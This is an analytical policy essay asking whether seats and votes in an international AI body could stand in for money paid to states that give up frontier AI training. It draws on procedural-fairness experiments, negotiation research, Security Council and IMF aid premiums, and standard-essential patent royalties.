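Procedure can change perceived fairness and still have little effect on acceptance, because perceived fairness must in turn change acceptance. In the experiment with adults on religious symbols, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.29, and moving from the lowest to the highest perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.38 in acceptance. Multiplying the two gives the referendum's effect on acceptance through fairness, about 0.11. Winning raised acceptance by 0.32 directly and by another 0.07 because winners thought the procedure fairer.

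This last effect, which appeared in 25 of the 27 comparisons, helps to explain why earlier researchers were more optimistic. People who think a procedure was fair are much more willing to accept the decision, but some of them think it was fair because they won. Surveys that relate perceived fairness to acceptance therefore overstate the procedure's effect. In 2009, Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 with experiments that changed the procedure itself. Only three of those examined acceptance of the decision.

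People who imagine a decision tend to overestimate how much its outcome will affect their reaction, as Ståhl and colleagues note from earlier research. The Swedish results fit this, since the outcome had an average effect of 0.39 in the imagined decisions and 0.21 in the real ones. But the average effect of procedure was also smaller in the real decisions, at 0.02 against 0.05. The imagined and real decisions also covered different topics, so the comparison is rough.

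Arnesen reports a similar pattern in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, based on two survey experiments with the general public. People who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who did not, while having influence over the decision generally did not make it more acceptable. Arnesen concludes that citizens prefer little involvement in making decisions. That preference may not extend to governments, which employ staff to take part in meetings.

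Even though the outcome has a stronger effect on acceptance, a leading state might still offer voice if it had to give up very little to do so. The near-zero effect of the procedure itself is a stronger reason to doubt the offer. The experiments also don't show how much money voice could replace, because participants never had to choose between the two. They only said how they felt about a decision that had already been made. A recipient state can refuse to sign, so the leading state would want to know how much less money the recipient would accept if it also had a seat.

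### When voice softens a loss

The optimistic and pessimistic results may differ largely because they involve different kinds of decisions. Most research on procedure deals with decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit or the choice between two candidates for a post. Esaiasson and colleagues mainly studied policies that affect many people at once. They cite Leung, Tong and Lind, who suggest that procedure matters less when people react together to something like a tax increase. A general ban on frontier training would resemble the tax increase more than the building permit, though an agreement negotiated with a single country might not.

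The size of the loss matters as well. In Earle and Siegrist's survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Skitka and colleagues argue that the same holds for people with a strong moral conviction about the right outcome. A government that regards frontier AI as essential to its security would probably react similarly, while one that never expected to build it might be easier to satisfy.

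Being heard is therefore most likely to help people accept a loss when the loss is modest, the decision is still open and they believe that the decision-maker will weigh what they say. It probably helps more when they would otherwise have no say at all, and when leaving them out would be conspicuous.

A decision-maker can also gain from giving people a voice without giving anything up. MacCoun warned that people's preference for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". The Swedish experiments suggest that such manipulation would not get people to accept many decisions they dislike, but it might still win goodwill. In the experiment with the two departments, students respected and trusted the manager more when they could argue their case (4.89 against 3.93 on a seven-point scale), even if they had heard that the manager favoured the other side.

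Esaiasson and colleagues think that fair arrangements could build long-term trust in an authority among people who keep rejecting particular decisions. If so, honest consultation may do more to keep members in an agreement than to persuade them to sign it.

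## Whether the fair-process effect holds for states

The experiments on being heard measured how students, employees and citizens reacted to decisions. A state has no feelings of its own, so a fair procedure can change what it does only by influencing the leader who approves an agreement, the officials who estimate its value, the diplomats who negotiate it, or the voters who can punish a government for signing.

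Diplomats, officials and voters see different parts of the procedure. A diplomat may spend months in the talks and will know whether other countries settled the text beforehand. An official in the finance ministry may see only the figures, and most voters will see a few news reports. A diplomat who comes home feeling well treated still has to persuade a minister who wasn't there. Researchers have studied diplomats and voters much more than the leaders and officials who would usually decide how much compensation to ask for.

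### Diplomats

Albin and Druckman (2014), in *Procedures matter*, compared 12 bilateral and 10 multilateral trade negotiations to see whether fairness was associated with more effective agreements. They divide procedural justice into four parts: the talks include everyone the outcome will affect, each party gets a hearing and impartial treatment, nobody imposes the agreement, and the parties can see how decisions are made. Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens are divided, and it covers equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, help for those in need, and compensation for undue burdens. Coders rated how closely each negotiation followed these principles.

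Procedural justice correlated very strongly with effectiveness in both groups of cases, and significantly more strongly than distributive justice did. Distributive justice made a difference only where negotiators also followed the procedural principles. Payment for restraint would count as compensation, a form of distributive justice, so this result suggests that money and fair procedure are complements. It doesn't suggest that a fair procedure would let a leading state pay less. A generous offer might achieve little if the recipient thinks the talks were rigged.

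Results are more mixed for environmental negotiations, which researchers have coded in the same way. The sample had ten negotiations with two to four parties and ten with at least 20. Procedural justice was associated with more effective results in the large negotiations and less effective results in the small ones. Distributive justice was only moderately related to effectiveness in either group. In bilateral arms control talks, however, procedural justice had a particularly strong positive relationship with effectiveness. The evidence could therefore support either view of whether fair process helps when a leading state deals with one recipient at a time.

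In the environmental cases, "effectiveness" was an index with five equal parts: how many issues the parties resolved, how quickly they agreed, how many of them supported the agreement, how comprehensive it was, and how far it produced joint rather than one-sided gains. The index did not measure how much a party gave up or whether it later kept its promises.

The samples are also very small. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Causation could run the other way too, since parties that are close to agreement risk little by being open and polite. And the measures overlap a little, because coders may well rate an agreement that nearly everyone supports as one that nobody imposed.

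Studies of single negotiations are better at establishing the order of events. Monheim (2015) compared the Copenhagen climate conference, the world trade talks at Doha that followed the collapse in Seattle, and the talks on the Cartagena biosafety protocol. In each case, how open and inclusive organisers made the process affected whether the talks moved from deadlock towards agreement. Depledge (2005), writing about climate talks, warns that too much concern with procedural equality can also prevent agreement, because small countries can use the rules to delay and powerful ones may lose patience.

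Fair treatment may help because it makes negotiators more willing to solve problems together. Wagner and Druckman (2010), in *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in negotiators' statements from eleven intergovernmental negotiations. Later research supports the idea that procedural justice leads to more problem-solving, which leads to agreements with more joint gains. Trust is a plausible reason, since a government that trusts the other side might admit, for example, that it cares more about protection from being cut off than about extra chips. The leading state could then offer a cheaper package that the recipient values just as much. Fair procedure would then have lowered the cost of the deal, but the recipient would not be accepting a seat in place of goods.

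Evidence on whether agreements last comes mostly from civil wars. Druckman and Wagner (2016) discuss the 1996 Abidjan Peace Agreement in Sierra Leone. The government and the rebels sent many of their messages through intermediaries, public statements and action on the battlefield. The process was neither fair nor transparent, and the agreement failed to bring a lasting peace, though peace agreements can fail for many other reasons. In their overview of the research, Druckman and Wagner also report that peace agreements lasted longer when negotiators followed principles of equality in the outcome. That finding supports a fair division of benefits at least as much as a fair procedure.

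Diplomats may not mean the same thing by fairness as the researchers who code their negotiations. Albin (2002) contrasts scholars' concepts of fairness with those that delegates hold and apply, and pays particular attention to who sets the agenda and who is represented. A recipient might get a vote and still complain that the leading state decides what comes to a vote. States also use complaints about fairness as a bargaining tactic. Narlikar, in *Fairness in International Trade Negotiations*, notes that both rich and poor members of the World Trade Organization fill their speeches and proposals with appeals to fairness, justice and legitimacy. If a leading state granted a seat in response to every such appeal, it would encourage more of them.

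### Leaders and officials

Leaders and officials have more experience of losing under agreed rules than most participants in the experiments on procedure. A politician who regularly loses votes in parliament may accept defeat more easily than a student, but may also be quicker to recognise a consultation that is only for show.

Esaiasson and Öhberg's *The moment you decide, you divide* (2020) is one of the few works to compare how politicians and citizens assess fairness, and is part of a debate about whether politicians decide more rationally than the people they represent. The title suggests that people split over whether a procedure was fair once they know who has won. If politicians do this too, a minister whose country keeps losing votes in an AI body will come to think the votes are unfair, however carefully the leading state designed them.

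Research on the wider elite, including people outside government, relies on surveys in several world regions. It starts from the idea that people who are satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair an international organisation is will also consider it legitimate. But satisfaction and perceived legitimacy are both opinions held by the same person at the same time. Someone who likes the United Nations for other reasons will probably rate it well on everything, including its voting rules.

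Some leaders may value a seat as recognition of their country's rank. Rohan Mukherjee's theory of why rising powers accept institutions they consider fair is based on this motive. Officials are more likely to value a seat for the influence it brings, and they can estimate how often their vote would change a decision and what the change would be worth. If their vote would almost never change a decision, respect alone is unlikely to make a finance ministry reduce its demand for material benefits.

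### Voters

Voters matter most when an agreement needs ratification or becomes an election issue. France's parliament refused to ratify the European Defence Community in 1954, although an earlier French government had proposed it. A procedure that voters consider fair could make such a defeat less likely, even if the government would have signed without it.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The survey covered UN action on military conflict, UN action on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Some people read one favourable sentence about an international organisation, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

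| What people read about the organisation | Type | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It has good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | Procedure | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | Performance | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | Performance | 0.368 |
| It gives an equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

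All six effects were statistically significant when the researchers combined the three policy areas. The effects averaged 0.38 for procedure and 0.43 for performance, so the two look about equally important.

The outcome mattered far more in the Swedish experiments, but the average effect of procedure that Esaiasson and colleagues found was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as both of these averages. The studies tested different kinds of outcome. Getting their own way on a particular decision raised people's acceptance by 0.33 in the Swedish experiments, whereas a sentence about an organisation's good work did little for people's confidence. Confidence and acceptance are different measures, so the comparison is only approximate. But a recipient state would be deciding about its own loss, so the larger outcome effect is more relevant.

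Of the six qualities, an equal say is the closest to a seat with a vote, and it had the smallest effect. The effect was not significant in any of the three policy areas taken separately. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that real effects are probably larger than the measured ones, because people hear about an organisation repeatedly and react more to bad news than to good. They may be right, but the same reasoning would apply to the other five qualities.

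Every quality except an equal say made a significant difference for the IMF, but none did for climate. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that people expect more of an organisation with more authority. If so, an AI body that could block a model's release would have to meet higher standards than one that only published reports.

Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May*, tested something closer to losing a veto. They described a global climate conference to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. For some participants the conference decided by consensus, which lets a single country block a decision, and for others by majority vote. They also varied whether decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved them.

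Participants in both countries understood that automatic implementation would reduce their country's control. Only Americans saw a significant loss of control from majority voting. Yet neither change significantly affected how legitimate people thought the conference was. Even the largest change, from consensus with approval at home to majority voting without it, had no statistically significant effect on the share who considered the conference's role appropriate. The 95% confidence intervals were 18 percentage points wide in both countries, so an effect of several points remains possible.

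This seems to be bad news for a government that hopes to present a veto to its voters as a gain. People with more interest in international politics even rated the conference as more legitimate when it had more authority. But many people already supported the conference, and nobody had to imagine their country giving up an industry. Other experiments in the same two countries found that people had less confidence in organisations described as having extensive authority over their members, and that information on procedure and performance had larger effects than information on authority.

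The most encouraging evidence for substitution among voters comes from three survey experiments on cross-border air pollution in Europe, each with 3,000 participants, in Germany and the United Kingdom. Both the process and the expected results affected support for an agreement, and people tolerated poor results less when the process was also poor. A good process may therefore make people somewhat more patient with disappointing results, particularly when an agreement will take years to work. But people still cared about results, and good results did not make them think much better of the process.

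Newer research uses stronger methods. *Public opinion and international organizations*, the introduction to a collection of articles, cites a panel study that followed citizens over several years and large field experiments on social media. It is still mainly about what the public thinks of international organisations, which is only distantly related to what a government would sign.

### Whether states obey rules because they seem fair

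Lawyers and political scientists have looked for the fair-process effect in what states do after they join an agreement. Franck's *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) tries to explain why powerful states obey rules that nobody can force on them. Franck argues that a rule pulls states towards compliance when they believe it was made and operates through a proper process.

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes add that states often break treaties because the text is unclear or they lack the means to comply, not because they have decided to cheat. A country that lets restricted chips through its ports may simply have too few customs officers. The remedy is then to help the country and discuss the problem with it, which is easier if it accepts the rules as fair.

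Hurd's *After Anarchy* (2007) distinguishes obedience out of belief in a rule's legitimacy from obedience out of fear or self-interest, and applies the distinction to the UN Security Council. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, smaller states argued at length against the great powers' veto. They failed to remove it but accepted the UN Charter anyway. In Hurd's account, the debate helped make the Council legitimate in their eyes. This is about as close as history comes to a test of voice without influence on the outcome. But the great powers had made clear that there would be no United Nations without the veto, so smaller states had good reason to sign even if the debate had not persuaded them that the Council was legitimate.

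Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give a more general reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little change, and that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they create a greater temptation to cheat.

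This selection problem would be severe in an agreement on frontier AI. Suppose 100 countries received seats, promised not to train frontier models and kept the promise. If 95 of them had never been able to train one, their compliance would be almost no evidence that the seats had an effect. The useful evidence would come from the other five and from similar countries that had refused to join.

The selection argument shows that a high rate of compliance can't establish that fairness has an effect. Fairness might still matter when the temptation to cheat is modest or when a government is unsure what a rule requires, and these are the cases where Chayes and Chayes's argument is most convincing. For a state that believes a secret training run would transform its security, Downs and his co-authors are probably closer to the truth.

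### How much carries over to frontier AI

Nobody has directly tested whether a government that believes it was treated fairly will accept less compensation for restraint, as a leading state would be relying on it to do. Researchers could test this by asking serving officials to choose between packages that randomly vary the money, model access and votes. Their choices would show how much money they would give up for a vote, at least hypothetically. Until then, the case has to rest on evidence from settings that differ from this bargain in several ways.

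The stakes are much higher for states that forgo frontier AI. Trade negotiators deal with far larger sums than the Swedish students did, but both sides usually expect to gain from a trade agreement, whereas a government that forgoes frontier AI expects a loss. Arms control is a closer parallel because it involves security, but the parties often limit their weapons together, while a state that receives seats and votes may have to stop as the leading state carries on. As with individuals, a fair procedure will probably matter least where the stakes are highest.

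Recipient states can also refuse an offer and wait for a better one or turn to a rival, which participants in the experiments on procedure could not do. The results therefore apply best to a state with little choice, perhaps because export controls already keep it from buying enough chips. Giving such a state a say might reduce its resentment, but it would save the leading state little money, because the recipient had little to give up.

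The officials who felt respected in the negotiations eventually leave office, and their successors inherit the obligation without having had that experience. The United States, for example, had a large part in negotiating the Paris climate agreement but left it after a change of president. Career diplomats provide some continuity, and a permanent seat gives each new government its own chance to be heard. Any lasting effect of voice is therefore more likely to come from regular participation than from extensive consultation before signing.

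Governments also have to defend a bargain at home. An individual can accept a loss because the procedure felt fair, but a minister who did so would have to justify it to the finance ministry, the armed forces and the companies that had hoped to build the models. A seat may help by letting the government claim that it did not simply give in. That claim will persuade fewer people if voters care as little about an equal say as the surveys suggest, and a yearly payment may be easier to defend than a vote on a technical committee. Where voters have little power, the leader's personal reaction matters more, but researchers know least about how leaders react.

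## What seats in international bodies have been worth in money

A finance ministry estimating what a promised vote is worth can look at how much money earlier votes have brought in. Economists have measured the extra aid and loans that came with some seats in international organisations. Their estimates leave out what a state might gain from prestige or from influence over technical standards.

### How to price a seat

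The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected members that serve two-year terms. Regional groups nominate the ten and the General Assembly elects them, so some countries serve far more often than others, as Brazil has compared with Paraguay. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) begins with a simple comparison of developing countries, which implies that members got more than four times as much American aid as non-members. This overstates the value of a seat, because much of the gap comes from other differences between the countries that win seats and those that don't.

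They then compared each country with itself, using American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. In simplified form, they estimated:

log of aid = effect of a Council seat + the country's usual level + the level for all countries that year + regional trend + other influences

Comparing a country's aid with its usual level removes lasting differences between countries, such as size or friendship with Washington. Comparing it with the level for all countries that year removes changes that affect everyone, such as a cut in the American aid budget. The effect of the seat is then how far a country's aid departs from its usual level while it serves, after adjusting for those yearly changes.

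Rotation helps because members have to leave after one term, whether or not they are in favour. *Trading Favors?* (2020) uses the same rotation to identify when a less powerful country becomes strategically important. But winning a seat isn't random, and a government that is becoming more active abroad may gain both a seat and more aid. Serving on the Council may also simply make a poor country's needs better known.

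Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations in two ways. First, they checked whether aid rose before the election or stayed high after the term, since either would mean that something other than the seat was probably responsible. Second, they compared quiet years with important ones, identified by counting New York Times articles that mentioned the Security Council. Countries start campaigning years ahead, so they can't arrange to serve during a crisis. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known they would be members when the United States sought support for invading Iraq.

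The IMF's board offers a cleaner test because some countries take turns holding seats in an order set in advance. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, studied two groups of African countries that do this. Where countries compete for seats, skilled governments may win more of them, governments that expect a crisis may try harder, and great powers may favour compliant candidates, all of which would make a seat look more valuable than it is. The African rotation was not perfectly neutral, since countries with fast growth and weak administrations were somewhat more likely to get a seat, so Luongo adjusted for both.

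### The Security Council premium

On average, a developing country's American aid rose by 59% while it served on the UN Security Council, and its aid from UN agencies rose by 8%. These increases were worth about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN, in mid-1990s prices. The American increase was significant only at the 10% level, and the UN increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

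The averages don't show the large difference between years. The percentages below are converted from Kuziemko and Werker's estimates, and only those for important years are statistically significant.

| Kind of year | Change in US aid | Change in UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | −8% | −10% |
| Somewhat important | +54% | −6% |
| Important | +169% | +53% |

In an important year the typical member could expect an extra $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN.

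The timing also suggests that the seat brought the extra aid. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country was elected to the seat. American aid then rose by about half in the election year and was about double its usual level in the second year of service. It fell almost to normal once the term ended, although the country's needs presumably hadn't changed.

The United States may also have been behind much of the increase in UN aid. Among the five largest UN aid agencies, only the children's fund, UNICEF, gave members significantly more in important years, an increase of 63%. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been an American.

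The size of the premium is less certain than its pattern. Kuziemko and Werker used the logarithm of aid and counted years without aid as one dollar, so even a small grant after a year without aid looks like an enormous percentage increase. When they left out the years without aid, American aid rose 40% in important years, and members in quiet years got 41% less than usual. Two other ways of handling years without aid gave increases of 58% and 86% for important years. In an earlier draft with the same title, Kuziemko and Werker (2004) estimated that American economic aid rose 77% in a typical important year.

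The dollar amounts are uncertain for the same reason. The $45 million is a rise of about 170% over the sample's average of $26 million in American aid per country per year. A 40% rise would be only about $11 million.

### Seats and loans at the World Bank and the IMF

Using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found in *Development aid and international politics* (2009) that Security Council members also received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009) found that members were more likely to have an IMF programme. There was some evidence that these programmes came with fewer conditions, but the loans were no larger.

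The World Bank's board makes most of the Bank's major decisions. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, asked whether countries on the board receive more money. They looked at the Bank's two main lenders, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which lends mainly to middle-income countries, and the International Development Association (IDA), which gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries.

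Developing countries on the IBRD's board received more than twice as much from it as other countries, an average bonus of $60 million in loans. The bonus was larger when many countries wanted to borrow. Kaja and Werker think informal boardroom habits explain the bonus better than voting power does. A loan is worth much less than a grant of the same size. If a country would otherwise have paid three percentage points more in interest, a $60 million loan saves it $1.8 million a year.

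Research found that a board seat had no significant effect on how much money a country received from the IDA. Board members received more than other countries before 1989, but that advantage has since disappeared. Over the same period, staff ratings of each country's policies began to have more influence on how the money was divided, and sitting on the board did not noticeably improve a country's rating. A shared pool of AI computing time could work in the same way. If a published formula allocated the computing time, a seat on the pool's board would bring in less, but countries without a seat would have less reason to worry.

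Luongo found that a seat on the IMF's board brought a country roughly four more loan conditions a year. The seat did seem to give governments more access, however. IMF directors took part in 10 of 19 loan negotiations when the borrowing African country had a national on the board, and in 34 of 196 when it did not.

Luongo argues that governments on the board wanted some of the extra conditions, though the conditions could also be a sign that great powers put pressure on board members. The increase was largest for conditions that weakened organised labour or made a programme more popular. Conditions requiring the spending cuts and trade liberalisation that Washington favours did not increase significantly. If he is right, the seat helped leaders stay in office, a benefit to them that does not show up as money and may not help their citizens.

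### Whether the country gains

Extra aid doesn't always make a country better off. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, compared elected members with similar countries that did not serve. Over the two years of membership and the two years after, members' economies shrank by 3.5% relative to the others. Members also became less democratic and restricted the press more, and the harm was greatest in countries that were already undemocratic. One plausible reason is that a leader with more aid to hand out depends less on public support.

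The 3.5% is uncertain because countries that win election may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for. Evidence on individual projects is less negative. Dreher, Klasen and colleagues found that World Bank projects in countries with a seat on the Security Council or the Bank's board were, on average, no more likely than others to be rated poorly. Projects were more likely to be rated poorly if the country was on the Security Council and had a lot of short-term debt.

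The government decides whether to accept a seat as compensation, so a president who expects $16 million in flexible aid may value the seat highly even if the country gains nothing from it. A leading state that wants the agreement to outlast that president should be wary of relying on such payments.

### Why the money depends on the vote

A rotating seat on the Security Council carries very little formal power. Kuziemko and Werker cite O'Neill's index of voting power, which gives each permanent member 19.6% of the total and each rotating member less than 0.2%. But a resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members need four others even when they all agree, and a government that wants to go to war may want more than nine.

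*Buying Votes and International Organizations* uses records of Council votes from 1960 to 2015 to examine how the United States has bought support with its own aid and with IMF loans. It argues that a major power pays a country openly when its own public approves of that country, and otherwise pays through an international organisation, where the payment is easier to hide.

Kuziemko and Werker could not show that the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. But vote buying explains better than the alternatives why the premium disappeared in quiet years. It also suggests that a seat on an AI body would bring in little money if the body decided nothing a leading state cared about, or if that state could ignore its decisions. Handing out many seats would probably also lower the price of each vote. Earlier research on aid and votes in the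 UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, found mixed results.

A government that sells its vote can't also use it for its own purposes. Adding the full price of the vote to the full benefit of influencing safety rules therefore overstates the value of a seat on an AI safety board, unless the country would have voted the payer's way anyway. Having a vote can also expose a country to retaliation. The United States cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War.

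It also matters who pays for a country's vote. If Washington gives a country a seat as compensation for restraint and later has to pay for its vote, Washington has postponed part of the bill without reducing it. The recipient does better if China wants the vote too, because some of the money would then come from a state that had no part in the original offer. But Washington might then have created votes for Beijing to buy.

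The old premium may no longer apply at the UN. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* reports that President Trump has reduced American funding and withdrawn from major UN agencies. According to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*, the administration planned in August 2026 to pay $725 million of the roughly $4 billion the UN says it is owed. It had demanded spending cuts and measures against Chinese influence before it would release the rest. A 59% increase in American aid is worth less to a country whose aid has shrunk, and nothing to one whose aid has ended.

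### What states have paid for seats and votes

Countries also spend money to obtain seats. Australia reportedly spent about A$25 million to win a Security Council seat for 2013–14. If it thought it had an even chance of winning, the seat would have had to be worth at least A$50 million to justify the expense. Australia receives no development aid, so it must have wanted something else, such as influence, information or standing. Campaign spending can also buy goodwill that lasts whether or not the country wins.

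Switzerland's place on the IMF board is a rare example of countries trading voice for money. Most IMF members share a board seat with other countries. Luongo recounts that Switzerland used foreign aid to secure a larger share of votes and a continuing place on the board. The Central Asian countries in its group received aid and gave up their chance to hold the seat. They apparently valued money more than a turn on the board, though a turn was worth little to any country that knew it would have little influence there.

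Votes can be cheap when the seller has no stake in the issue. Japan has given aid to several small countries that vote with it in the International Whaling Commission. In 2000 Dominica's environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned after his government sided with Japan against a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific, and he accused Japan of using aid to get the vote. Japan has denied buying votes. A country that catches no whales loses little by voting with whaling countries, but a recipient state's vote on AI may concern its own economy and security.

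The Board of Peace, which Trump chairs and first proposed as part of his plan for Gaza, put an explicit price on a permanent seat. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the administration wanted at least $1 billion from countries seeking one. The charter sent with the invitations, which Magid published in *Full text*, limits members to terms of up to three years, renewable by the chairman, but exempts any state that contributes more than $1 billion in cash within the first year. The White House told reporters that there was no minimum fee for joining, according to DW.

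A government that pays the $1 billion gets one vote on the Board, where every majority decision needs the chairman's approval. The chairman can remove a member unless two-thirds of the members object. He can also dissolve the Board at any time, and it lapses at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it. If the Board lasted 20 years, a permanent member would have paid for 17 years beyond the three-year free term, or about $59 million a year before interest. If it lapsed at the end of 2027, the payment would have bought no extra time.

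Few governments seem to have been eager to pay. Reuters' *What is US President Donald Trump's 'Board of Peace'?* counts more than two dozen founding members, but Britain, France and Germany refused to join. In late 2026 the Board had received less than 2% (under $340 million) of the $17 billion pledged, mainly by the United States, Gulf states and Muslim countries, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace envoy to visit Russia and Japan*. World Israel News' *US pressing Israel to hand over billions of frozen Palestinian tax revenues* repeated the percentage in December 2026. No state can therefore have paid a full $1 billion out of those pledges, though one could have paid separately, so the $1 billion is an asking price. Any state that did pay might have cared more about rebuilding Gaza, or about pleasing Trump, than about the vote.

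### A yearly value and what it would buy

The Security Council estimates can give a rough idea of what a seat on an AI body might bring in, if leading states wanted its members' votes as much as the United States has wanted votes on the Council. A typical year on the Council adds 59% to a country's American aid and 8% to its UN aid. A low-income country that receives the sample's average of $26 million a year in American aid and $14 million in UN aid would therefore gain about $17 million. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, so that is about $34 million in today's dollars. A seat on the World Bank's board would add little, since such a country borrows mainly from the IDA.

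The equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so a modest cluster of 1,000 would cost $30 million to $50 million at the same price per chip. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, and electricity and staff would be extra.

| Situation | Extra aid per year, today's prices | H100 chips it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Serving in a quiet year | About nothing | None |
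| Serving in an average year | $34 million | 700 to 1,100 |
| Serving in an important year | $106 million | 2,100 to 3,500 |
| Average over all years, with and without a seat | $2 million | 40 to 70 |

The last row reflects that the developing countries in the sample were on the Council in only 6% of the years. A permanent seat on an AI body would avoid that problem, but its yearly value would still depend on how many important decisions came up.

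The extra aid from an average year on the Council would pay for roughly one modest cluster, with about 0.07% of the computing capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre. For a country that gives up little more than the cost of inspectors and customs checks, $34 million a year could cover much of C. Canada and Germany receive no development aid, so by this calculation they would gain nothing.

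## What influence over standards and model behaviour rules is worth

A seat on an AI body might help Canadian and German companies profit if the body wrote technical standards, though it would bring neither country extra aid. A standard is an agreed specification, such as the size of a shipping container or the way a phone exchanges data with a mast. Most standards are voluntary, but governments turn some into law. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, requirements such as safety tests and product labels now affect nearly 90% of world trade, up from 15% in the late 1990s.

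### How helping to write a standard brings in money

The most direct gain comes from patents. A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can follow a standard without using the patented invention, so every maker of a compatible product needs a licence. A company with engineers on the committee that writes a standard can try to get its own inventions included.

A company can also avoid the cost of adapting its products if the international standard matches its home country's rules. It can then sell one version everywhere, while a competitor may need a second version for export. The World Bank puts the cost of complying with standards and getting certified at up to $425,000 per firm in low- and middle-income countries.

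Engineers who attend the meetings also learn what a standard will probably require long before it comes out, so their employers can start designing sooner. Attendees can also ask for rules that suit their own industry. For example, Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, has approved residue limits for only 66 of the 1,144 pesticides that countries regulate in rice. A rice exporter that uses a pesticide without a Codex limit may face a different limit in each market, and would gain if a delegate persuaded Codex to set a limit for it.

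Countries get most of the benefit of a good standard whether or not they helped to write it, so a seat on a standards body is worth only the difference between the standard a country gets with the seat and the one it would have got anyway. For example, Malcom McLean, the American trucking entrepreneur who standardised the shipping container in the 1950s, let the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) use his patents for free. The World Bank cites an estimate that standard containers raised trade between industrial countries by nearly 800% over 20 years.

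### From proposal to royalty

*Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations* (Rysman and Simcoe, 2008) examines four large standards bodies that follow similar procedures. When companies notice that their products need to work together, the body forms a committee. Members propose solutions and are expected to disclose any patents that might cover them. The committee then seeks a consensus, usually more than a simple majority but less than unanimity, and the body publishes the result. The whole process often takes several years.

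One part of the 5G mobile standard shows how a proposal can lead to royalties. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Ankara, published polar codes, a method for correcting errors in received signals. Huawei developed the method further, patented ways of using it and proposed it to 3GPP, the consortium that writes mobile standards. Qualcomm and others favoured a different method. In 2016 the consortium chose polar codes for the channels that carry control signals and the rival method for those that carry users' data, so makers of 5G phones now need both.

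Huawei later capped its royalty for all its essential 5G patents at $2.50 per device, according to ABI Research's *What's Huawei's New Patent Strategy?*. A company that sold 100 million 5G phones a year would owe Huawei at most $250 million a year. Huawei, a Chinese company, had the engineers and lawyers to turn the original idea, which came from Turkey, into licensing income.

### What the returns have been

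Qualcomm's licensing unit brought in about $5.6 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026). That was 14% of Qualcomm's sales but close to 30% of its profit. In *Advancing Innovation with Openness* (2025), Huawei reported 2024 licensing revenue of about $630 million, roughly 0.5% of its sales. Over the years, Huawei has paid nearly three times as much in royalties as it has received.

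Owning many patents doesn't guarantee a large income. The patent news site ip fray reports that China now has the largest share of standard-essential patents in key technologies, yet its leading patent owner earns about a ninth as much from licensing as Qualcomm.

Qualcomm's licensing income depends on its inventions as well as its seat on standards committees. The company spent decades on research and also bought inventions, including those of the wireless company Flarion, which it acquired for about $600 million in 2006. A country with no such company would have nothing to license, even if it received a vote on a standards committee.

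Rysman and Simcoe tried to separate the effect of the standards body from the quality of the invention. They collected 724 American patents that companies had disclosed to four standards bodies by 2006 and counted how often later patents cited them, which is a rough measure of a patent's importance. Even before disclosure, these patents received about twice as many citations as an average patent, so the standards bodies were evidently attracting inventions that were already important.

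They then compared each patent with itself before and after disclosure, as the studies of Security Council aid did with countries. Citations rose by 19% to 47%. This estimate is closer to the standards body's own effect, but companies tend to disclose a patent shortly before the committee reaches a consensus, when the technology may be gaining importance anyway. Disclosure also brings publicity, which could raise citations without raising income.

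The same problem came up when the US Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against the chip designer Rambus, accusing it of gaining market power by hiding patents from a standards body. Rambus replied that its technology was better and that the body would have chosen it even if it had known about the patents.

If licensing income rose in step with citations, a company earning $100 million a year from its patents would gain $19 million to $47 million a year from a standard. Rysman and Simcoe don't make that conversion, and income may not follow citations so closely. Most of their patents cover computing and communications, and all the disclosures are at least 20 years old, so the study offers only indirect evidence about AI.

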